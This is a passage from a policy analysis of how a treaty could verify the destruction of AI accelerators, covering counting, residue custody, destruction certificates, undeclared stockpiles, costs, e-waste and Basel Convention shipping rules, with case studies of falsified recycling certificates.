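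Plants that process plutonium in bulk have the same difficulty. Marvin Miller of MIT argued in 1990 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) couldn't meet its own detection goals at the large ones, for both technical and political reasons, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

Weighing is especially bad at detecting missing memory stacks. If a module weighs one kilogram (again an assumed figure), 10,000 modules weigh 10 metric tons, and one standard deviation of the mass balance is 10 kilograms. All 50,000 HBM stacks in those modules weigh a little over 9 kilograms, so a host could remove every one of them and probably not trigger an alarm.

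Smaller batches make it easier to notice a missing module. In a batch of 20, an error of 0.1 percent is a fiftieth of a module, so the loss of one would be obvious if the operator emptied the machine between batches. Nuclear accountants can't rely on this method, because a thief can take a few grams of plutonium from every batch and stay under the alarm level each time. Shoman cites a finding by Avenhaus and Jaech that more frequent balances don't necessarily improve detection and sometimes make it worse. A working module is easier to protect because it has to be taken whole. Removing the HBM from every module would still go undetected, though, because the memory is about 0.1 percent of the weight whatever the size of the batch.

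Counting avoids measurement error. As Shoman puts it, "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate." The U.S. Department of Energy applies the same distinction to nuclear sites. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero at a site that handles separate items, and any other result is a reason to investigate. Some MUF is normal at a site that processes material in bulk.

Inspectors can count accelerators individually only until the machine shreds them, so they should do their main accounting at the feed slot, matching each module that enters to one on the day's list. This would reveal even one missing module out of 10,000 sealed modules that arrived. Weighing the residue then provides a rough check that nobody diverted whole trays. Counting can't distinguish a real module from a dummy, so it is only as reliable as the performance tests on the sample.

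### Guarding the residue

Guarding the 2-millimeter fragments is useful even though nobody can rebuild an accelerator from them, because the inspectors may need to measure them again if someone disputes their size. A host with access to old residue could also add it to a new bin to replace missing weight, or present the same fragments as the remains of two different batches.

The procedure can be simple. Workers empty the machine and its filters into numbered drums, weigh the drums and close them with seals from both parties. The drums stay on camera until a truck takes them to the smelter. There, an inspector checks the seals, weighs the drums again and watches workers empty them into the furnace. If nobody is worried about the designs, workers could mix the fragments with residue from many other accelerator models instead of smelting them.

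Before the melting, the two sides should put a few small samples under joint seal and keep them until the period for disputes ends. For a secret chip, the samples would have to stay in the host's country.

Custody matters much more if the host uses a coarse shredder. A bin of 38-millimeter pieces might contain intact HBM stacks, so the shredded modules should stay on the register until the furnace has melted them. With 2-millimeter fragments, an inspector could reasonably certify destruction at the shredder.

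### What a certificate should record

The treaty drafts require a destruction certificate but don't specify its contents. A useful one would record at least:

- every identifying number of each module, including the one on the label, the one inside the chip and the one in the treaty register
- the results of any tests before destruction, and whether the module counts toward a quota
- the machine, the method, the fragment-size limit and the largest piece that inspectors found
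- the place, the start and finish times, and any jams or gaps in the camera recording
- the seals that inspectors removed, the drums that received the residue, and the weights before and after
- the names and signatures of the host's official and the inspector who watched

The inspector should sign only for events they witnessed, so melting needs its own document, signed at the smelter. The technical body should match each certificate to one register entry before closing that entry, so that a host can't get credit twice for the same module.

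### Certificates that proved worthless

In October 2017 an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say that he had bought hard drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data on them. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Morgan Stanley accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

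In 2016 the bank's brokerage arm closed two data centers and hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The mover at first sent the equipment to a specialist firm, which logged it in a database, wiped or destroyed the devices, and issued certificates for those it destroyed. The bank had direct access to the database but didn't look at it. The mover soon stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another company, which believed they had already been wiped. That company issued "certificates of indemnification", which stated only that it had taken possession of the drives and assumed the risk of losing them. The mover emailed these to the bank as certificates of destruction, and the bank didn't review them. The bank also kept paying the mover for wiping that no longer took place.

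Most of the missing drives had not turned up by 2022. The bank recovered 14 of them in 2021, and 13 of those held at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information in total. E-Scrap News, a trade publication, put the cost of this and related failures at more than $163 million. Customers who sued alleged that the bank had canceled an earlier contract with IBM to save about $100,000.

No one at the bank checked the documents against the devices. Anyone who read the certificates would have noticed that they carried another company's letterhead and gave no evidence of destruction. The bank had sensible rules for backup tapes, including destruction within 24 hours, random sampling of the destroyed tapes, and certificates that named the method. None of the 40,000 tapes the mover handled met those rules. The only evidence that 8,000 of them were destroyed is an email from about 18 months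 later, whose sender said that the lot number didn't match.

A smaller incident in the same order shows why a certificate should include every identifying number. When the mover disposed of 61 servers containing 244 drives, its first certificate didn't list the individual drives. A corrected version did, but the serial numbers didn't match the bank's. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so the bank had to resolve the mismatch with information from the manufacturers.

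A dispute between Apple and GEEP Canada, a recycler in Ontario, involved theft from inside the plant. Between 2015 and 2017 Apple sent GEEP nearly 532,000 iPhones and about 45,000 iPads and watches to destroy. According to E-Scrap News (2020), which obtained the court records, Apple alleged that employees moved devices out of view of the cameras, altered the books to account for the missing weight, and shipped the devices out as "copper bearings". GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for devices that people later used in China.

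GEEP didn't dispute the thefts but blamed them on three "rogue employees". No court decided whether the company was responsible. Apple dropped the suit one day before its fifth anniversary, when the case would have ended automatically, according to iDrop News' *Apple Drops Lawsuit Against Recycler That Resold iPhones Instead of Destroying Them*.

Serial numbers revealed more of the loss than weight did. The Logic's *Apple sues Ontario electronics recycling firm* reports that Apple found about 18 percent of the devices, or roughly 100,000, active on phone networks. The suit also says that at least 11,766 pounds of devices left the plant undestroyed, a figure GEEP confirmed. At about 130 grams per phone, that minimum weight equals only around 40,000 phones. GEEP's plant seems to have lacked an outside witness who scanned each device as it entered the shredder. Cameras couldn't replace that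 witness because employees knew where the blind spots were.

Equipment may be exported after a recycler accepts it. In 2014 and 2015 the Basel Action Network, a Seattle group that campaigns against exports of hazardous waste, hid GPS trackers in about 200 old printers and monitors and dropped them off around the United States. *BAN names companies involved in exporting* (Paben, 2016) reports that 40 percent of the 152 deliveries that reached American recycling companies went abroad. Of the 168 companies that handled tracked devices, 75 were part of a chain that ended in export. The group considered nearly all the exports likely to be illegal.

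Basel Action Network's *Following the Smoke* (2025) reports on ten American waste brokers. Eight held R2v3 certification, an industry credential meant to prevent harmful exports, and one had recently won a contract to handle sensitive electronic waste from the US Department of Defense. The group says exporters may routinely declare hazardous electronics as raw metal or working equipment. It also put trackers in devices it handed in to the retailer Best Buy, and says they later appeared in shipments overseas. Best Buy requires recurring audits of its recyclers and the firms downstream, according to Resource Recycling (2025).

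The Basel Action Network founded a competing certification, e-Stewards, so it has an interest in finding fault with R2. It does not accuse the ten brokers of specific crimes. Lingelbach (2017), in *In My Opinion*, accepts that trackers can identify possible wrongdoing that deserves investigation, but objects that the group's reports lead casual readers to presume that every recycler named is complicit.

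Even with those reservations, the studies show that certifying a company doesn't establish where a particular load went. What was missing was control over custody after the first handover. A treaty could require sealed drums with trackers that both sides have approved, and an inspector at the smelter to receive them. As with the printers, a strange route or a lost signal would be a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating.

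People discovered these failures because the goods reappeared at an auction, on phone networks or on a tracking map. A stolen accelerator in a secret government data center might never connect to a public network, so inspectors can't count on discovering a false certificate later.

### Accelerators that nobody declared

Even perfect certificates cover only the accelerators that a host has declared. Suppose a share *u* of its total stock is undeclared, and it destroys a share *d* of the declared stock. The share of the total that remains is:

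1 − *d*(1 − *u*)

If *d* is 90 percent and *u* is 5 percent, the host destroys 85.5 percent of its accelerators and keeps 14.5 percent, not the 10 percent the other side expects. About a third of what remains is undeclared, so nobody is monitoring it.

| Share of declared stock destroyed | Remaining if none is undeclared | If 1% is undeclared | If 5% is undeclared | If 20% is undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
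| 30% | 70% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 20.8% |

Deeper cuts need a more accurate count. If a host leaves 5 percent of its accelerators undeclared and destroys 30 percent of its declared stock, it keeps only 2 percent more accelerators than the other side expects. If it destroys 90 percent of its declared stock, it keeps 45 percent more, and if it destroys 99 percent, it keeps nearly six times as many.

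People disagree about whether anyone can count that accurately. Greenblatt, who proposed the simple deal on destroying chips, thinks intelligence agencies could easily get within 5 percent, and that this would be accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal. He doesn't expect governments to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records should exist. Each government could also help by trying to prove its own numbers.

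One respondent found this plausible, even likely, but thought it hard to be confident. They cited a chart in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, in which estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis differ by 50 percent. The respondent doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers within the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust records from American chipmakers, and a crisis would leave little time to check them.

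If the true figure were halfway between two estimates that differ by 50 percent, each would be off by 20 percent, or four times Greenblatt's margin. Other estimates differ by more. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 AI chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could produce 200,000 or less that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats 800,000 as double the highest public estimate.

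The estimates may differ partly because people were counting different things. Huawei could ship chips made from stockpiled dies, which an estimate of current manufacturing capacity might leave out. Its 910C also combines two logic dies, so a count of dies differs from a count of packages. Analysts also have to guess how many wafers go to AI chips and how many of the dies work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI dies a year if they made nothing else.

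The gap in estimates of Huawei's output also overstates the uncertainty about China's total stock, which includes chips from other years and makers. If Huawei's 2025 output were a fifth of the total, underestimating it by 20 percent would miss only 4 percent of the stock, which is within Greenblatt's margin. Estimating it at 200,000 when the true figure was 805,000 would miss about 15 percent. Smuggled Nvidia chips could add to either error.

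A count of a million accelerators that is accurate to within 5 percent could still miss 50,000, enough for a dangerous secret stock. A rival whose estimate could be wrong by that much would struggle to prove that the hidden accelerators existed. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A host could therefore try to hide 50,000 accelerators by spreading them over 50 sites of 1,000 each, although this would make it harder to use them together in one training run.

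Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem when they concentrated on declared sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, they repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, which now also investigates suspected secret sites using tips from national intelligence agencies. The stronger system has had no known major failures. But uranium and plutonium are easier to track than accelerators because they emit radiation.

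Negotiators could start with shallow cuts if they are unsure how many accelerators the host has. If they want the remaining stock to be no more than 10 percent larger than agreed, a first cut of 30 percent would meet that limit even if 23 percent of the host's accelerators were undeclared. But a 90 percent cut would meet it only if the undeclared share were about 1 percent or less. The two sides could begin destroying hardware while they compared sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports, and make deeper cuts only as their estimates improved.

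## Cost, speed and electronic waste

Deep cuts would mean destroying a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A million accelerators is a convenient unit for estimating the work and a plausible size for one country's program. According to Epoch AI figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies had the equivalent of 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computers abroad.

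Nobody seems to have measured how long destroying accelerators takes or what it costs. The working rates and unit costs below are therefore assumptions unless a source is named.

### What a million accelerators weigh

An Nvidia GB200 rack, which holds 72 accelerators, weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. A million accelerators would fill about 13,900 racks weighing 19,000 tons in total. Older hardware is lighter. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* lists a server with eight H100s at about 90 kilograms, or 11,250 tons for a million accelerators, excluding the racks.

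Only the logic dies and HBM have to be destroyed, and they are a small part of that weight. A million modules weigh 1,000 tons at one kilogram each without heat sinks, but these parts weigh only 2 to 4 tons in total, depending on whether each package has one logic die, like the H100, or two, like Blackwell.

Modules are easy to remove from an H100 server but not from a GB200 rack, where each circuit board carries an ordinary processor and two accelerators. Each tray holds two of these boards (Supermicro, 2025). Technicians would have to saw out the piece of board that each accelerator package is soldered to.

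### Machines and days

The NSA's minimum rate of 100 devices an hour applies to devices that are mostly lighter than an accelerator module, but a larger machine could probably destroy 100 modules, or 100 kilograms, an hour. Running for 70 percent of a 16-hour day, it would destroy 1,120 modules a day, and ten machines would destroy a million in about three months.

| Fed into the disintegrators | Weight per million accelerators | Time with ten machines |
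|---|---|---|
| Packages on sawn-out pieces of board (0.3 kg each, assumed) | 300 tons | 27 days |
| Modules without heat sinks | 1,000 tons | 89 days |
| Whole eight-GPU servers | 11,250 tons | 2.8 years |
| Whole 72-GPU racks | 19,000 tons | 4.6 years |

The last two rows also assume that a larger shredder has already cut the steel frames into pieces that fit the feed opening. Grinding steel to 2 millimeters would blunt many knives for no benefit, so grinding whole racks is a poor choice even if the host has years to do it.

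Smelting would be quick by comparison. Boliden expanded its Rönnskär smelter in Sweden in 2012 to take about 120,000 tons of electronic scrap a year. At that rate, it could melt the residue of a million modules in three days. But a smelter blends scrap with ore and has other customers, so smelting the residue would probably take several weeks.

If the machines are five times slower than assumed, the host can buy five times as many, but finding enough technicians may be harder. If a technician needs ten minutes to open a server, take out one module and unscrew its heat sink, a million modules would take about 167,000 hours of labor, or roughly 330 technicians working for the three months.

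Inspection time depends mostly on how many modules the inspectors test. Suppose it takes half an hour to load eight H100 modules into the inspectors' server, run the performance test and unload them. Testing a sample of 3,000 modules, enough to detect 1,000 missing accelerators with 95 percent confidence, would keep one server busy for 17 days. But if the agreement sets a quota and counts only modules that pass the test, inspectors have to test all one million, which would take 63 servers running alongside the ten disintegrators.

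With one inspector at each test server and two at each disintegrator, working in two shifts with days off, the full program needs about 230 inspectors for three months, or 57 inspector-years. That is far below the 1,000 inspector-years implied by Shavit's pace. Accelerators from a GB200 rack would take longer to test because they need liquid cooling and inspectors would have to test them four to a tray, before anyone sawed up the boards.

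### The world's stock

Destroying 20 million accelerators at the same rates would take 200 disintegrators for three months or 50 for a year. Whole racks would weigh about 380,000 tons and modules alone 20,000 tons. These figures are rough because many of the 20 million are smaller than Nvidia's chips.

The count is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count is also out of date. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter.

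The New York Times, as quoted by Chip Briefing, projected 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, assuming the number doubles every nine months. That is probably too high, because Epoch AI applies the nine-month doubling to the computing capacity added each quarter, and part of that growth comes from newer chips being more powerful.

The work would fall mostly on the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries destroyed the same fraction of their capacity, the United States would need about seven times as many machines and inspectors as China, or seven times as long. A schedule that required both to destroy equal fractions by the same date would have to allow for this difference.

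### The cost of destruction

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disintegrators with filters | 12 at $250,000, including two spares | $3 million |
| Test servers in shielded rooms | 63 at $150,000 | $9 million |
| Technicians | 167,000 hours at $60 | $10 million |
| Inspectors, with travel and housing | 57 years at $300,000 | $17 million |
| Guarded trucks | 100 loads at $20,000 | $2 million |
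| Buildings, cameras and guards | Lump sum | $20 million |

The total is a little over $60 million, or about $60 per accelerator. Estimates cited by Epoch AI imply that the parts of an H100 server other than its eight GPUs cost about $75,000, and the test server price used here is double that to cover shielding. The lump sum is the least reliable number in the table, because a host with accelerators at 50 sites would need either 50 sets of guards and cameras or many more guarded trucks.

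Disarmament programs have a bad record on cost. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to destroy its chemical weapons for less than $2 billion, but the program cost around $40 billion. Much of the increase came from the danger of the agents and from local opposition to burning them. Accelerators contain no such agents, so an overrun on that scale is unlikely, but disputes between inspectors and hosts could easily double the time needed and the wage bill.

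### The value of what is destroyed

Prices for 72-GPU racks rose steeply in 2026, and estimates differ. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a GB200 rack and $6 million to $6.5 million for the newer GB300. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the GB300 at about $5 million. Wing VC is an investment firm, but its figure is the better evidence because it comes from purchase orders reviewed in August 2026.

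Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, costs $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. Other quotes run from $5 million to $8.8 million. Bernstein, another bank, expects $9.1 million, Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

| Hardware | Price per rack | Price per accelerator | One million accelerators |
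|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $2.8–3.4 million | $39,000–47,000 | $39–47 billion |
| GB300 | $5–6.5 million | $69,000–90,000 | $69–90 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $7.8 million | $108,000 | $108 billion |

Destroying a million accelerators would therefore cost about 0.15 percent of what the cheapest of these racks are worth. Even if the $60 million estimate is ten times too low, it would cost only about 1.5 percent.

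These prices are for complete new racks, and a host could keep many of the parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, so a million would cost $55 billion, about half as much as the racks. H100s sold for an average of about $25,000, based on a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that Epoch AI cites, so a million new ones would cost about $25 billion.

The shortage of 2026 has interrupted the fall in the price of computing power that should have made used H100s worth less. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, computing power that cost $25,000 in late 2022 would have cost around $8,000 four years later. But a GB300 rack, estimated in 2025 to cost $3 million to $4 million, was priced at $5 million in the August purchase orders, and owners of old accelerators can charge more when new ones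 are expensive.

Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and related computing products between early 2022 and October 2025 adds up to about $264 billion, based on figures tabulated by Epoch AI. This is a minimum for what buyers originally paid for the world's stock of 20 million chips, because Nvidia made only about half of them. Destroying all 20 million at $60 each would cost around $1.2 billion.

### Compared with other electronic waste

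The world produced 53.6 million tons of electronic waste in 2019, according to a UN estimate cited by the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste. The UN later estimated 62 million tons for 2022. At the 2022 rate, the world throws away 19,000 tons of electronics in under three hours. Scrapping every rack in the 20-million-chip estimate would add about 0.6 percent to one year's total.

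The racks would make up a larger share of the waste from AI. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 study by Wang in Nature Computational Science, forecasts that generative AI will produce 1.2 million to 5 million tons of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030. The racks' 380,000 tons would be 8 to 32 percent of that. According to IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns*, the study forecasts that the yearly amount will rise from 2,600 tons in 2023 to as much as 2.5 million tons.

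The high end of the forecast now looks doubtful. At the weight of a GB200 rack, 5 million tons is about 265 million accelerators, all of which owners would have to scrap by 2030. The New York Times expects only 200 million to exist at the end of 2028. The low end corresponds to about 63 million, which is easier to believe. This check is crude because future racks may be heavier and the study used its own server model.

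Most of the waste from a destruction program would also have been produced within a few years anyway. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so owners would otherwise scrap today's stock by the early 2030s. If an agreement also limited new production, total waste over the decade would probably fall.

### Dust, batteries and coolant

Cutting circuit boards to 2 millimeters releases a fine dust of glass fiber, resin and metal. Scimex's *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030* lists lead and chromium among the toxic metals in electronic waste. Boards may also contain nickel, beryllium in some connectors, and brominated flame retardants, which can form dioxins if they burn at too low a temperature. Workers at the disintegrator therefore need filtered exhaust and respirators, and those who change the filters face the greatest risk.

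Aluminum dust can explode, which is another reason to remove heat sinks before shredding. Lithium batteries are a more common cause of fires at recycling plants. Server boards often have a small battery for the clock, and some racks have large backup batteries. A cutter that pierces a battery can ignite the whole feed, so technicians have to remove them first.

The coolant in a liquid-cooled rack is usually water with propylene glycol and chemicals that prevent corrosion and bacterial growth. It isn't very poisonous, but it should go to a treatment plant rather than down a drain. Wet fragments also clog the screen and lose weight as they dry, which would make the mass balance inaccurate, so workers should drain and dry the hardware before weighing it. A few data centers submerge their servers in fluorinated liquids instead. Some of these liquids last for a very long time in the environment,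 so a specialist should collect them.

### Sending residue abroad

The hardware may have to be shipped abroad for melting, either because the host has no suitable smelter or because the other side wants the work done in a third country. Such shipments have been harder to arrange since January 1, 2025, when changes to the Basel Convention brought all electronic waste under its consent procedure. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any countries on the route, and the shipment can't leave until the importing country consents in writing.

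The rules divide electronic waste into two classes. Entry A1181 covers hazardous waste, including certain circuit boards and anything with enough lead, cadmium, mercury or similar substances to be dangerous. Entry Y49 covers all other electronic waste. Both entries explicitly include the material produced by shredding, so a host can't avoid the procedure by shredding its accelerators first. Working accelerators might also count as waste if they cross a border to be shredded, because the Convention's test for waste includes whether an item is going to a listed disposal or recycling operation.

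A stricter amendment, in force since 2019, bars EU and OECD members that have accepted it from sending hazardous waste to countries outside the EU and OECD. Germany, for example, could not ship hazardous residue to a neutral smelter in Kazakhstan. The ban does not apply to Y49 waste.

The Recycled Materials Association's *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* notes that the United States has never joined the Convention. Members may not trade this waste with a nonmember without a separate agreement, though an OECD arrangement allows some of this trade. Electronic waste can enter the European Union with prior notification and consent, so American residue could in principle go to Rönnskär.

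Destroying and smelting accelerators in the host's own country avoids all of this. If that isn't possible, the two sides should obtain the consents before shredding begins, or drums of residue will need guarded storage for months. Read literally, the rules also cover a bag of fragments that an inspector wants to take home for analysis, so an agreement on chip destruction could include a separate clause for samples.

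### Recovering metal without restoring function

Recyclers usually recover the most value from electronics by reusing working parts, but the treaty drafts forbid reusing AI chips unless the technical body authorizes it. Wang's study estimates that reuse, repair and recycling could cut AI's electronic waste by 16 to 86 percent. A ban on reusing accelerators would prevent reductions at the top of that range for accelerators, but not for the rest of the server.

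Fine shredding can also waste precious metals. The gold on a circuit board is a very thin coating, and when the board breaks into small pieces, some of the gold sticks to plastic, some sticks to steel, and some ends up in the filters. If a recycler then sorts the pieces with magnets and air jets, it loses any gold that went into the wrong pile, so recyclers often prefer coarse pieces.

Sorting causes most of that loss, and a destruction program doesn't need to sort. If workers send all the residue, including the dust from the filters, to a copper smelter, the molten copper collects nearly all the gold, silver and palladium. The smelter may have to press the dust into blocks so that it doesn't blow out of the furnace. The aluminum and tantalum go into the slag, and nobody is likely to recover them.

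Where permanence and metal recovery conflict, requiring permanence in an agreement would lose little money. If modules contain 200 grams of gold per ton, as good computer boards typically do, a million modules contain 200 kilograms, worth about $26 million at $4,000 an ounce. That would pay for almost half of the estimated cost of destruction, but it is only $26 per accelerator.

### Parts that a host could keep

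Accelerators make up only about 5 percent of a rack's weight. Judging by what each part does, most of the rest would help a cheating state very little. Lenovo Press says the GB300 rack's 50-volt power shelves and metal bar meet a standard specification, so the shelves could power other equipment built to it. The technical body could save time by publishing a list of permitted parts in advance.

| Part | Keep? | Reason or condition |
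|---|---|---|
| Steel frames, rails and cables | Yes | Easy to buy anywhere |
| Power shelves | Yes | Inspectors open or X-ray them first |
| Pumps and cooling units | Yes | Drained and checked inside |
| Storage drives | Yes | Host wipes them; no use as accelerators |
| Ordinary processors | Yes, if easy to separate | Useful in any server |
| General network cards | Probably | Also useful for joining accelerators into a cluster |
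| Switches that link GPUs within a rack | No | Little use without accelerators |
| Accelerator boards without packages | No | A host could mount a hidden package on one |

A power shelf has plenty of room to hide a module, and an inspector weighing a heavy frame could miss the extra kilogram. Spending two minutes inspecting each of the 250,000 trays in 13,900 racks would add about 8,300 hours, or four to five inspector-years. That costs much less than shredding 18,000 tons of harmless metal.

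### Memory during a shortage

Memory was scarce throughout 2026. According to analysts quoted by Chip Briefing, makers of phones and other gadgets were struggling in late July to pass on price rises of 80 to 100 percent from a single quarter. Bernstein expects the newest generation of HBM to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, whereas Epoch AI gives a usual range of $10 to $20.

A GB200 rack holds up to 13.4 terabytes of HBM and 17 terabytes of ordinary memory, according to Gigabyte. Destroying a million of its accelerators would destroy about 186 million gigabytes of HBM, worth $2.8 billion at $15 per gigabyte. The public might object to destroying that much memory during a shortage. In August 2026, an anonymous Reddit user alleged that a technology company was smashing more than 100 laptops with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and *Ex-Employee Claims Tech Firm Is Destroying 48GB RAM MacBooks* (Lilly,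 2026) shows that the allegation made news because of the memory shortage. One GB200 rack can hold about as much memory as 630 of those laptops.

Destroying HBM would not take memory away from phones, however, because phones can't use HBM stacks. If owners are allowed to replace their accelerators, they will order new HBM and make the memory shortage worse. If the agreement caps the number of accelerators, demand for HBM will fall, and manufacturers can switch some factory lines back to ordinary memory.

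High prices make it more important to break every stack. A 36-gigabyte stack is worth $540 at $15 per gigabyte and about $1,900 at $53. If each salvage attempt costs $50, the illustrative figure used earlier, the share of stacks that must work for salvage to break even is 9 percent at the lower price and less than 3 percent at the higher one.

The ordinary memory is a better candidate for release. It is much slower than HBM and is the same type that many phones use. A million GB200 accelerators come with about 236 million gigabytes of it, enough for nearly 30 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. Some accelerators can run on it, but a state that wanted it for that purpose could buy it on the open market.

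In GB200 racks, the ordinary memory is soldered to the board near the ordinary processor. Technicians could saw out the accelerators under inspection and recover this memory from the rest of the board later, under less security. Recovery is easier with Vera Rubin racks, which have far more ordinary memory and hold it on plug-in modules. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a total of 74.7 terabytes of ordinary memory and HBM per rack, of which about 21 terabytes is HBM.

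PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the memory in one rack at just over $2 million. That figure seems to exclude the HBM, which Nvidia sells as part of the GPU, and include some storage. If so, the host of a million Rubin accelerators could unplug and keep memory and storage worth up to $28 billion.
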